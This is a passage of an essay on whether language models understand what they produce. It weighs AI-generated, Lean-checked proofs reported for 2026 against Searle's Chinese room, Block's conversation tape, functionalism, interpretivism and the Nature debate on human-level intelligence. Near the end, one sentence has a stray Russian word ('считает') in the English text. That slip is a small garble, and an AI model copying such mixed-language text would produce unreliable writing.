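in which each x is 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and continue until the rest hardly affect the value. If an influential bit always exists, this takes few reads, and on most random inputs the quantum computer has no exponential advantage.

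Staff at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) chose the conjecture and built a research system that ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. It then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much of the work to credit to PSI's system and how much to the model. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August went through the argument and told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". An earlier human attempt at a proof, which Aaronson wrote about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

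The other theorem concerns two formulas for square tables of numbers. If a table has rows a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with plus and minus signs in the determinant and only plus signs in the permanent. For a table with 20 rows, either formula written out in full has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. But subtracting multiples of rows from each other gives the determinant with only a few thousand multiplications. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications allow no comparable shortcut for the permanent. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem.

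Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both came with Lean versions. By Anthropic's theorem, computing the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. With logarithms to base 2, n^k equals 2^(k·log n) for any fixed k. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, no fixed power of n is enough operations to compute the permanent for every n.

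Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) noted two days later that no human mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's proof. Lean had already accepted it, so for those two days at least, its correctness could not have come from an admiring reader.

### Faster software for biology

Language models have had similar success outside mathematics. Biologists use open-source neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones, but these programs can be slow and expensive to run. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model rewrote more than 30 of them in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. Claude also produced a low-memory mode for molecular systems that were previously too large for the programs to handle on one machine.

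The company chose the programs and set the goal, and it has an interest in a good result. But it is releasing the code, so anyone can run the old and new versions on the same protein, time them and compare the predictions. The times won't depend on what the user thinks of Claude.

### "Just by chance"

In the lecture that The Student Life reported, Emily Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows one of twenty stock answers. She gave the lecture before her 2025 book *The AI Con* came out, when models were much weaker. Even then, the remark was false if she meant it literally.

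Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. The probability of getting at least 90 right by guessing is

P = Σₖ C(100, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 90 to 100

which comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁴³, or roughly 10⁻⁴². Winning a lottery with odds of one in 14 million five weeks running is more likely. Problems without options, such as the altered arithmetic problems that GPT-4o mostly got right, leave even less room for luck.

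Luck can look like skill if people report only the hits. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, warns in the paper by Alon and colleagues that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures are important for anyone who wants to know how often a model succeeds. But selective reporting can make a guesser look good only when each guess has a reasonable chance of being right. A psychic who tries a hundred first names in a full theater will name someone's dead relative, but nobody will produce a valid proof about permanents by trying even a hundred billion random texts.

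On a more charitable reading, Bender probably meant that a language model produces likely text, that nothing in the process aims at truth, and that any true text is true by accident. This claim has consequences we can check.

One is that the process should follow the majority even when it is wrong. Before May 2026, most of what people had written about the unit distance problem favored Erdős's conjecture. A system that only produced plausible continuations of this literature would have defended the conjecture, or at best repeated that it was open. The speed of matrix multiplication is a similar case. The school method of multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications, and since the late 1960s researchers have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often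 expressed extreme confidence that the answer was 2. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4.

The charitable reading also leaves out that developers now train models partly on problems whose answers a program can check. This training selects for correct answers whether or not the network has an aim, much as natural selection produced birds that can fly without aiming at flight. Even in ordinary next-token training, truth and likelihood are related, because in mathematical writing the most likely next line often follows logically from the previous one.

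Bender makes a better point about sources in her lecture. A search engine directs people to a page whose author they can judge, she said, whereas a chatbot's words "didn't actually come from anybody". That is a good reason to be cautious about a biography of a Russian commander. It matters much less for a formal proof, because anyone who doubts the proof can run the checker again without knowing who wrote it.

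### Was the answer already there?

If a model didn't guess the answer, it may have remembered it. Memory explains many good scores on old tests, which is why researchers change the names and numbers. But it can't be the whole explanation when nobody had solved the problem before. Alon and colleagues searched for earlier work behind the unit distance proof. They traced its main ideas to several groups of number theorists, and complained that the model's paper hadn't credited them properly, but they didn't find the construction itself in any earlier work.

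Subbarao Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a subtler account, in which reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has trained on so many examples of written reasoning that it can combine fragments of them into something plausible, which a person or program can then verify. He thinks that models usually don't learn the general procedure behind the examples, and that they fail when a task is too far beyond what their training covered.

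The unit distance proof fits this fairly well. Every tool in it was known. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks people had missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination: a good mathematician who would spend serious time on the problem, try to refute a conjecture Erdős firmly believed, want to carry the grid over to other number systems, and know the right part of number theory. The model had the knowledge and could keep working on the problem. Wood believes a group of suitable experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent reading the model's proof, if they had had a reason to look for one.

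The nearest examples, however, led to a dead end. Sawin explains that the most natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed, and take more and more points. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound for every choice of system, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The bound improves only when the system keeps growing too. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He thought of letting them grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he got nowhere. A process that retrieved the closest match would have reached the same dead end, unless it could also tell that a less obvious route was worth the effort.

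VP ≠ VNP is harder to describe as retrieval. For decades the best-known approach to the problem was geometric complexity theory, a research program built on algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. A system that recombined what people had written about the permanent would presumably have relied heavily on it. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The proof adapts a tool that Volker Strassen devised for other purposes to split the problem into two cases, and settles one of them by diagonalization, which is among the oldest techniques in the field.

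A defender of retrieval could point out that Strassen's tool and diagonalization are in the literature too, but that would be equally true if a human had written the proof. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that was already known. He was correcting his own suggestion from May that the unit distance result might be a rare event, partly because the mathematics it needed already existed. By September he conceded that this suggestion had held up poorly.

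If "approximate retrieval" means finding something close to the answer and adjusting it, the retrieval theory predicts that models will fail on problems like VP ≠ VNP, and they didn't. If the term also covers choosing old ideas from distant fields and combining them in a new way that works, it covers most of what mathematicians do. In either case, the model does the retrieving, not the reader.

### Search with a checker

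Perhaps the models try an enormous number of possibilities until a checker accepts one. This search is much shorter if the checker can check each step. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. If the checker only reports whether the finished proof is correct, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5⁵⁰, so the model needs about 10¹⁵ attempts on average. If the checker tests each step before the model goes on, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 100 attempts at single steps.

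A model that is right half the time is already making extremely good proposals, so a critic would be wrong to credit its success almost entirely to the checker. Suppose each step is a line of 20 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 50. There are about 10³⁴ such lines. Even if a billion of them would serve equally well, a program typing at random would need about 10²⁵ attempts per step, while the model needs about two. Both use the same checker, so the difference comes entirely from the proposals.

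The figure of 100 attempts also assumes a checker that can identify which steps help complete the proof, and nobody has one for an open problem. Lean checks only whether a step is valid, and a valid step can be useless. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is valid at any point in any proof. To know that a step is useful, someone has to know already how the proof goes.

People sometimes supply the route to a proof that a model completes. Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians have since worked out how to translate it into a form that computers can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude completed the translation in 11 days. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or nearly two a minute, and Lean could check each one separately. The formalization was impressive, but human mathematicians had supplied the route.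 For VP ≠ VNP there was no known route, so the model had to choose its own intermediate goals, and Lean could confirm only at the end that it had chosen the right ones.

We can also work backwards from the number of attempts to the quality of the proposals. If a model produces a correct 50-step proof within about N complete attempts, each step must be right with a probability of roughly N^(−1/50). That is 87% for a thousand attempts, while an even chance of success on a single attempt requires 98.6%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but a model that searches less still needs better proposals.

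Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the unit distance proof in one shot. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's reasoning trace, writes that during that attempt it went quickly through a vast array of ideas, mostly for constructing a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Traces can be misleading, but if this one is roughly accurate, the search took place inside the model, which had to recognize the promising idea without a proof checker. GPT-4 had often lacked this kind of judgment in Stechly and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

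OpenAI used much more brute force on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Even if every agent had completed a new attempt at the whole proof each minute, which is a very generous assumption, they would have made only 53 million attempts. Guessing a 50-step proof with even odds at each step would take about 20 million times as many, and a proof for such a problem is expected to need more than 50 steps.

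The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a way to measure how much searching a proof requires, based on the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down, someone without them could try all 2ᵏ possible series, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs with the hints. Twenty bits allow about a million possible series, and sixty bits allow about 10¹⁸.

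Gowers thought the unit distance proof needed few hints. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit of information, though it would have surprised most experts, including him. Sawin suggested another, which was to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers wrote that he was relieved that the model had refuted the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't say this had happened, and he expected AI to soon solve problems that would be hard to explain away.

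*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* quotes his August remark that the most notable results from language models still tended to be examples or counterexamples. The November results are universal statements, so finding a single object by luck can't prove them. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem covers every polynomial of the relevant sort, and VP ≠ VNP rules out every possible shortcut of a certain size.

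In a search with a checker, the language model works with another machine. One could reasonably credit the combination rather than the language model alone, but that would not attribute any part of the solution to the user.

### Ideas from people

The last rival explanation is that the important ideas come from users' prompts, and people then credit the model for returning them. Sometimes this is roughly what happens. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of working with GPT-5 on a question about quantum complexity in September 2025. The model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson told it how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it came up with something better. He thought then that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but otherwise knew what they were doing. Aaronson deserves much of the credit in that case.

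A year later, people were contributing much less to some results. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", without suggesting how. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis specifies where certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, must lie. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie there. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Claude relied on decades of published research, but the person who wrote the prompt can't have steered it towards this result, because they had asked for a different one.

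Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, were equally frank about their part in a result of November 2026. They published a method for finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana had worked on it for about two years. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three checked, simplified and clarified the argument. Researchers normally have good reason to claim ideas as their own, so vanity is unlikely to have made them give the model too much credit.

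The Navier–Stokes solution is the hardest case to judge because the people involved disagree about where the method came from. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

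Lean can't show where anyone got the idea, though it can serve as a kind of time-stamp, showing who had a complete proof by a certain date. Computational Complexity (2026) observes that the Navier–Stokes papers have used it this way, to claim a theorem before a proper write-up, and that Buckmaster even held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents had a valuable head start, and their success is weaker evidence of originality than it first seemed. Much of the credit would then go to Buckmaster and Alpöge, not to the readers who were impressed by the solution. Human ideas in the prompt or the training data are a real contribution, but the illusion theory needs one that exists only in the reader's interpretation. Someone who hears the key idea of a proof also still has to find the proof, and OpenAI's agents ended up with one that a computer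 could check.

### Where no checker reaches

These results refute the strong claim where a checker, a clock or some other impartial test can judge the work. The ability to solve these hard problems lies in the models, or in the models combined with their search software, and not in the user's interpretation. A critic can still deny that solving a problem amounts to understanding it, but that objection depends on what understanding is, not on how generously the user reads the output.

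All this leaves the evidential claim intact and in one respect strengthens it. Wood expects that AI will often find it easier to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct argument, and she doesn't think mathematicians are prepared for this. The retracted results are examples, since each must have convinced somebody first. If trained mathematicians can't rely on their impression of a proof, other users have even less reason to rely on their impression of a chatbot's advice. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, but most users have no similar way to check the advice they get.

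A solved problem doesn't refute the weak claim either, because users can overestimate even a very capable system. A spectacular proof may make them overestimate it more. Someone who reads that a model has proved the Riemann hypothesis may trust what it says about a rash or a lease, just as the people in Vafa and colleagues' study expected a system that could do one thing to be able to do another.

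It is hard to say how much success on checkable problems should raise our opinion of a model's other work. OpenAI stresses that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, and the model's knowledge of English and ability to follow a long argument presumably carry over to other subjects. But models became good at mathematics and programming through rewards from programs that could check their answers, and developers have no such program for most other questions. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people need models to be right for the right reasons if they are to trust them where no one can verify the results.

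Some fields lie in between, because a test exists but takes time or money. Anthropic is sponsoring a protein design competition, with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 of the designs. Whether a protein attaches to its target doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the design. Amanda Guinzburg had no such test for ChatGPT's advice about her essays, but she knew what she had written, so she could see that ChatGPT had invented the quotations.

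## If a model solves the problem, is there a further question whether it understands?

When the proof checker Lean accepts a model's proof, a critic can grant that the proof is correct and that no reader imagined it, but still deny that the model understood anything. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator understands arithmetic, even though it gets its sums right. But the critic then has to explain what is missing when something solves a problem without understanding it, and philosophers were offering explanations long before language models existed.

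### A man following rules

The best-known explanation is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was answering researchers who thought that a program could literally understand a story. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A program from Roger Schank's group at Yale could work out that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions this. Searle replied with a thought experiment:

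1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain shapes back.
2. Unknown to him, the batches are background knowledge, a story and some questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers.
3. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
4. He is doing what a computer does when it runs the program, and he doesn't understand a word of the story.
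5. So running the program is not enough for understanding, in him or in a computer.

Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He agreed, but thought clear cases were enough for his argument. He understood English well, German badly and Chinese not at all, and he thought Schank's computer, like his car, understood nothing.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

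That answer makes the doubtful assumption that a person has the abilities of any process he carries out. Suppose a clerk memorizes a chess program and does its arithmetic without knowing that the numbers stand for a chess position. The clerk can't play chess or tell who is winning, yet the program's moves beat strong players. Searle could reply that playing well is different from understanding the game, and that he had already accepted that the room gives good answers. But then his case rests on the intuition that nothing in the room understands, which is what the systems reply disputes.

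In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that no single neuron understands language, though people do. This shows that parts without understanding can make up a whole that has it, but not that a running program is such a whole.

The rule book in Searle's room could contain the weights of a language model and instructions for what to multiply, instead of a list of replies. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, without stopping, the man would take about 4,400 years to produce a one-token answer such as "Madrid". It is easy to forget how much computation is involved when picturing a man with a rule book. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, because working faster wouldn't help the man understand Chinese.

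If the rules came from the model that proved VP ≠ VNP, the man would eventually hand out a valid proof that he could not read. Neither he nor the people outside, who had no proof before, would deserve credit for finding it. The room would have solved a problem, whatever we say about understanding.

This limits how far Searle's argument supports the strong claim. It may support the idea that the model has no intelligence, but not the idea that the user supplies all the apparent intelligence, because the answers in his room are good before anyone reads them.

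Stevan Harnad makes a related argument. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. At some point the symbols have to connect to perception or to interaction with the world. This is close to Bender and Koller's view of meaning, and it at least suggests what to change, since engineers can give a system a camera or a robot arm.

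### A tape of every conversation

Searle allowed his room any program at all. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a paper of 1981, described a particular one. His target was the idea that intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. He knew about ELIZA and thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. So he made his opponents a present of the assumption that "sensible" has a definition that needs no judge, and then described a machine that would meet the definition:

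1. The number of different strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite.
2. A very large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record these strings on tape.
3. The user types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
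4. The user types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour.

Block's imagined machine can reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

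He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we can't judge his skill from his results.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block guessed, arbitrarily by his own account, that there are 10¹⁵ sensible 20-word sentences, and he allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. This defends his argument well, but it also means the argument gives no reason to think any actual machine works this way.

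Language models certainly can't store a reply for every possible conversation. Gilestro's example is a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes. That is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from, so it can't have stored even all of that text. On Block's figures, a table with one reply to every possible opening sentence would need about 900 entries for each bit in the network, so the network is too small to store the first exchange, let alone an hour of conversation. Gilestro accepts that it can still memorize particular passages and test questions, so any single good answer might be memorized.

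Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent. He expected that if people ever built such a machine, they would give it ways of learning and solving problems, and that "the intelligence it exhibits is its own", even though they had made it. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what richness of processing his own machine lacked. But his example suggests that it is useful to ask whether somebody else had already thought of a clever output. Somebody had already thought of the pun, but as far as anyone has found, nobody had thought of the unit distance construction.

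### Understanding as a job

Searle's broader target was functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* defines as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever stuff plays those roles. On Block's account of functionalism, pain is partly a state that tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and an effort to get away from the source of the damage. A functionalist can likewise say that to understand fractions is to be in a state that lets one add them, spot a wrong sum, and cut a recipe by a third.

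A functionalist can agree with Block that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, even though people often describe functionalism as the view that anything that acts intelligent is intelligent. Suppose a user tells the machine that she is a vegetarian and later asks about restaurants. It prints a sensible suggestion because the programmers combined her diet with their knowledge of restaurants when they wrote the string. Nothing inside the machine works like a memory of her diet that combines with knowledge of restaurants.

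For a functionalist, then, a model's abilities and its inner workings both matter, and researchers can study both. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that what researchers have found inside the networks makes it increasingly hard to claim that models only imitate. They propose several tiers of understanding instead of a yes or no. They also find that models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. A functionalist might therefore credit a model with understanding addition but not rhyme.

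### Patterns in behavior

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson gave interpretation a larger role. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. Davidson considered how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings, and then look for the beliefs and meanings that make the best sense of what they say. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs this way.

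The interpretivist view resembles the illusion theory in tying beliefs to someone's interpretation, but it holds that the interpretation can be wrong. On this view, a belief is like a chair's center of gravity. A person who took the chair apart would not find its center of gravity among the parts, but it still determines when the chair will tip over, and anyone who thinks it is somewhere else will be wrong about when that happens.

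Such a pattern helps to predict what happens next, whereas one that an observer merely projects does not. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves. An observer who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win might predict its next move half the time, whereas a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Garfinkel's students also had a detailed picture of what their counselor thought, but the answers were random, so using that picture to predict the next one would have worked about as well as tossing a coin.

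ELIZA is a less simple case, because treating it as a therapist does predict some of its replies. If a patient mentions "my mother", it may well ask about the family. But we can predict more of its replies with a shorter description, that it looks for "my" followed by a family word. If a patient said "My mother tongue is Danish", ELIZA would ask to hear more about the patient's family. Only the keyword rule predicts this reply, so we have no reason to keep treating ELIZA as a therapist.

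Applied to language models, the same test gives mixed results. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, a person who assumed that a model had grasped every concept it could define would have been right about 73% of its judgments of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. That assumption captured something real, but it would not have helped much in predicting the word GPT-4o chose to rhyme with "out". When a model is working on a proof, someone who assumes that it knows algebra and is trying to reach a certain conclusion can predict a great deal about what it will do, and nobody has a short list of keyword rules that would predict it as well.

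Block's tape is also a problem for interpretivism. An observer could predict the machine perfectly by ascribing Aunt Bertha's opinions to it, so by Dennett's standard it seems to have them. An interpretivist must either accept this or add a condition about how the machine produces its replies, which concedes Block's point. A skeptic can also draw on Davidson's version, because his interpreter has to see what in the world prompts a speaker's words, and someone who only reads a chatbot's text sees none of this.

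### "Human-level intelligence" in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego. They argued that it does, starting from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

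They set out three tiers of evidence, according to an article Erika Johnson wrote for their university. The first is roughly the level of a Turing test. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and with the proofs of the following autumn there is now a case that models have reached the third.

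They also tried to remove requirements that people would fail. They argue that a model's fabrications don't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories, and that its lack of a body doesn't either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But Hawking had walked, eaten and handled objects for years before he lost those abilities. His example shows that a mind can do without most movement, but not that it could have developed without any.

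Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the argument is circular, because engineers build these models to produce the signs that functionalists take as evidence. Salvaggio would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and that concluding it does know the law takes a further inference.

The charge of circularity is fair when the test is whether a model impresses people, since a chatbot trained on human ratings will impress human raters. But schools also prepare pupils for exams, and examiners usually deal with this by setting questions the pupils haven't seen. Nobody can train a model to produce a proof of VP ≠ VNP that passes the proof checker Lean without the model actually proving it.

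Salvaggio concedes much of this for programming. Code either runs or doesn't, and "a machine that behaves as if it can code" is hard to tell from one that can. The same is true of proofs. Salvaggio's better examples are tasks where words are supposed to convey something the writer has lived through. A model can write about police brutality without ever having felt a baton in its back, and it can offer a lonely person consoling words but not company. These are real limits, though they concern experience and companionship more than intelligence.

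Salvaggio also claims that users of a language model are engaging with an abstraction of their own thoughts, and that the model's powers "do not come from within it". This factual claim has not held up. The user who told Claude in August to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had supplied one sentence of encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a bound on a related question, and that result was not a rearrangement of the user's thoughts.

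Another reply appeared in *Nature* itself. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the commentary treats people and models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Vannacci argues that we can already explain what a model does without appealing to intelligence, through the statistical optimization of token prediction, but have no such explanation for human thinking.

The training objective explains how the model came to exist much better than it explains any particular answer. To learn why Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Austin", researchers had to trace an internal step about Texas, which the objective doesn't specify. Even a complete account of the mechanism doesn't have to rule out an explanation in terms of intelligence. An engineer can explain a calculator's display entirely by its circuits, but the calculator still added two numbers.

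The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the idea of weighing evidence on this question. He compares AI to the conjurors Penn and Teller, who we know only simulate magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of methods they use. In the same way, he says, computers can only simulate intelligence because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. But neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals, so this description of computers is not enough to support his conclusion. He also needs a premise about what else people have that computers lack.

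His criticism of the commentary's definition is more effective. If "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence, the definition is circular. If it means tasks that people use intelligence for, then a machine might do them without intelligence, as Block's tape does.

### What would change the verdict?

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who call a model "just a next-token predictor" without specifying what it lacks. By the same reasoning, they write, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. But simple selection can produce complicated things. Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle, as well as Bender and Koller, because those critics specify what they think is missing. The paper doesn't argue that models think, and leaves the question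 open.

Gilestro goes further and calls a common pattern of argument the mimicry trap. A critic is committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic reclassifies it as imitation and keeps the original view.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Printers had refused to believe she wrote the poems, and eighteen prominent citizens examined her before vouching that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments. Even so, the comparison can't show that skeptics about AI are wrong. We know Jefferson was wrong because of what we know about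 people, and a critic of language models may be right for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

Gilestro offers skeptics a more useful challenge, which he calls the concession test. He asks them at what point, if models keep improving, they would admit that the models are no longer just mimicking. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run and that applies equally to people and animals, and they must give it before seeing the results.

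Some of the positions meet this demand much better than others.

| Position | What would change its verdict on a model |
|---|---|
| Searle | Evidence that it has the brain's power to produce understanding, for which he offers no test |
| Block | Evidence about whether it works out its replies or merely repeats other people's |
| Functionalists | Failure on new tasks, or inner states that play the wrong roles |
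| Interpretivists | A simpler description that predicts its behavior as well |
| Salvaggio | Signs of discernment, though Salvaggio doesn't specify any |
| Vannacci | Behavior that its known mechanism can't fully explain |
| Feser | Nothing it could do |

Vannacci does name a test, but no working machine could pass it, because a machine's behavior always comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same test would seem to imply, oddly, that people aren't intelligent either. Vannacci could answer that people are exempt because we got the concept of intelligence from them, but then intelligence would no longer depend on whether the mechanism has been explained.

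Feser would not be troubled by his place in the table, since he regards his view as a point about concepts. No observation could refute the statement that a photograph of rain isn't wet, and it is none the worse for that. Gilestro's demand therefore doesn't refute him, but it does show what his position costs. Suppose that real understanding, U, makes no difference to anything a model does or to anything researchers could find inside it. By Bayes' rule,

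odds of U after the evidence = odds of U before × P(evidence | U) / P(evidence | not U)

and the last ratio is always 1. Someone who starts out giving U one chance in a hundred will still give it one in a hundred after any number of proofs. For the same reason, they can't point to a model's failures as support. Feser does this when he writes that programs get tripped up because they don't grasp meaning. He adds that fixing such failures yields only a more convincing simulation, so failures confirm his view and successes never count against it.

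Believers should face the same demand. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even with a test, one has to specify the system being tested. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

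### Facts and the word

Many people who say that a model doesn't understand are making a prediction. They expect it to fail when the problem changes, to miss its own mistakes, or to produce nothing that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers can test such predictions, and have confirmed some and refuted others. In these cases the disagreement is about facts, and it would be clearer if people said what they expected to go wrong instead of using the word "understand".

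Other disagreements would survive any number of experiments. Suppose researchers traced every step by which a model proved VP ≠ VNP, and established which related problems it could solve and how well it could tell its good ideas from its bad ones. A functionalist could then decide whether the model understood. Searle and Feser would say that these findings didn't address the question. Yet all three could agree about what the model would do next. They disagree about what "understanding" requires, and *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post about the *Nature* commentary, suggests why one answer may never satisfy everyone: human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so a model can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

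The choice of word still matters, because people rely on it. When a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions, others expect the pupil to cope with new problems with fractions. Saying the same of a model invites the same expectation, and people who expected this of GPT-4o with rhyme would have been disappointed. So even those who don't believe understanding involves a hidden ingredient have a reason to be careful with the word.

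### Whose understanding?

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) is more interested in whether people will understand than in whether machines do. Collas считает the product of mathematics to be human understanding, which includes knowing where to look and which definitions are worth making, and calls theorems and proofs the residue. The idea comes from the Fields medalist William Thurston, who compared measuring progress by theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

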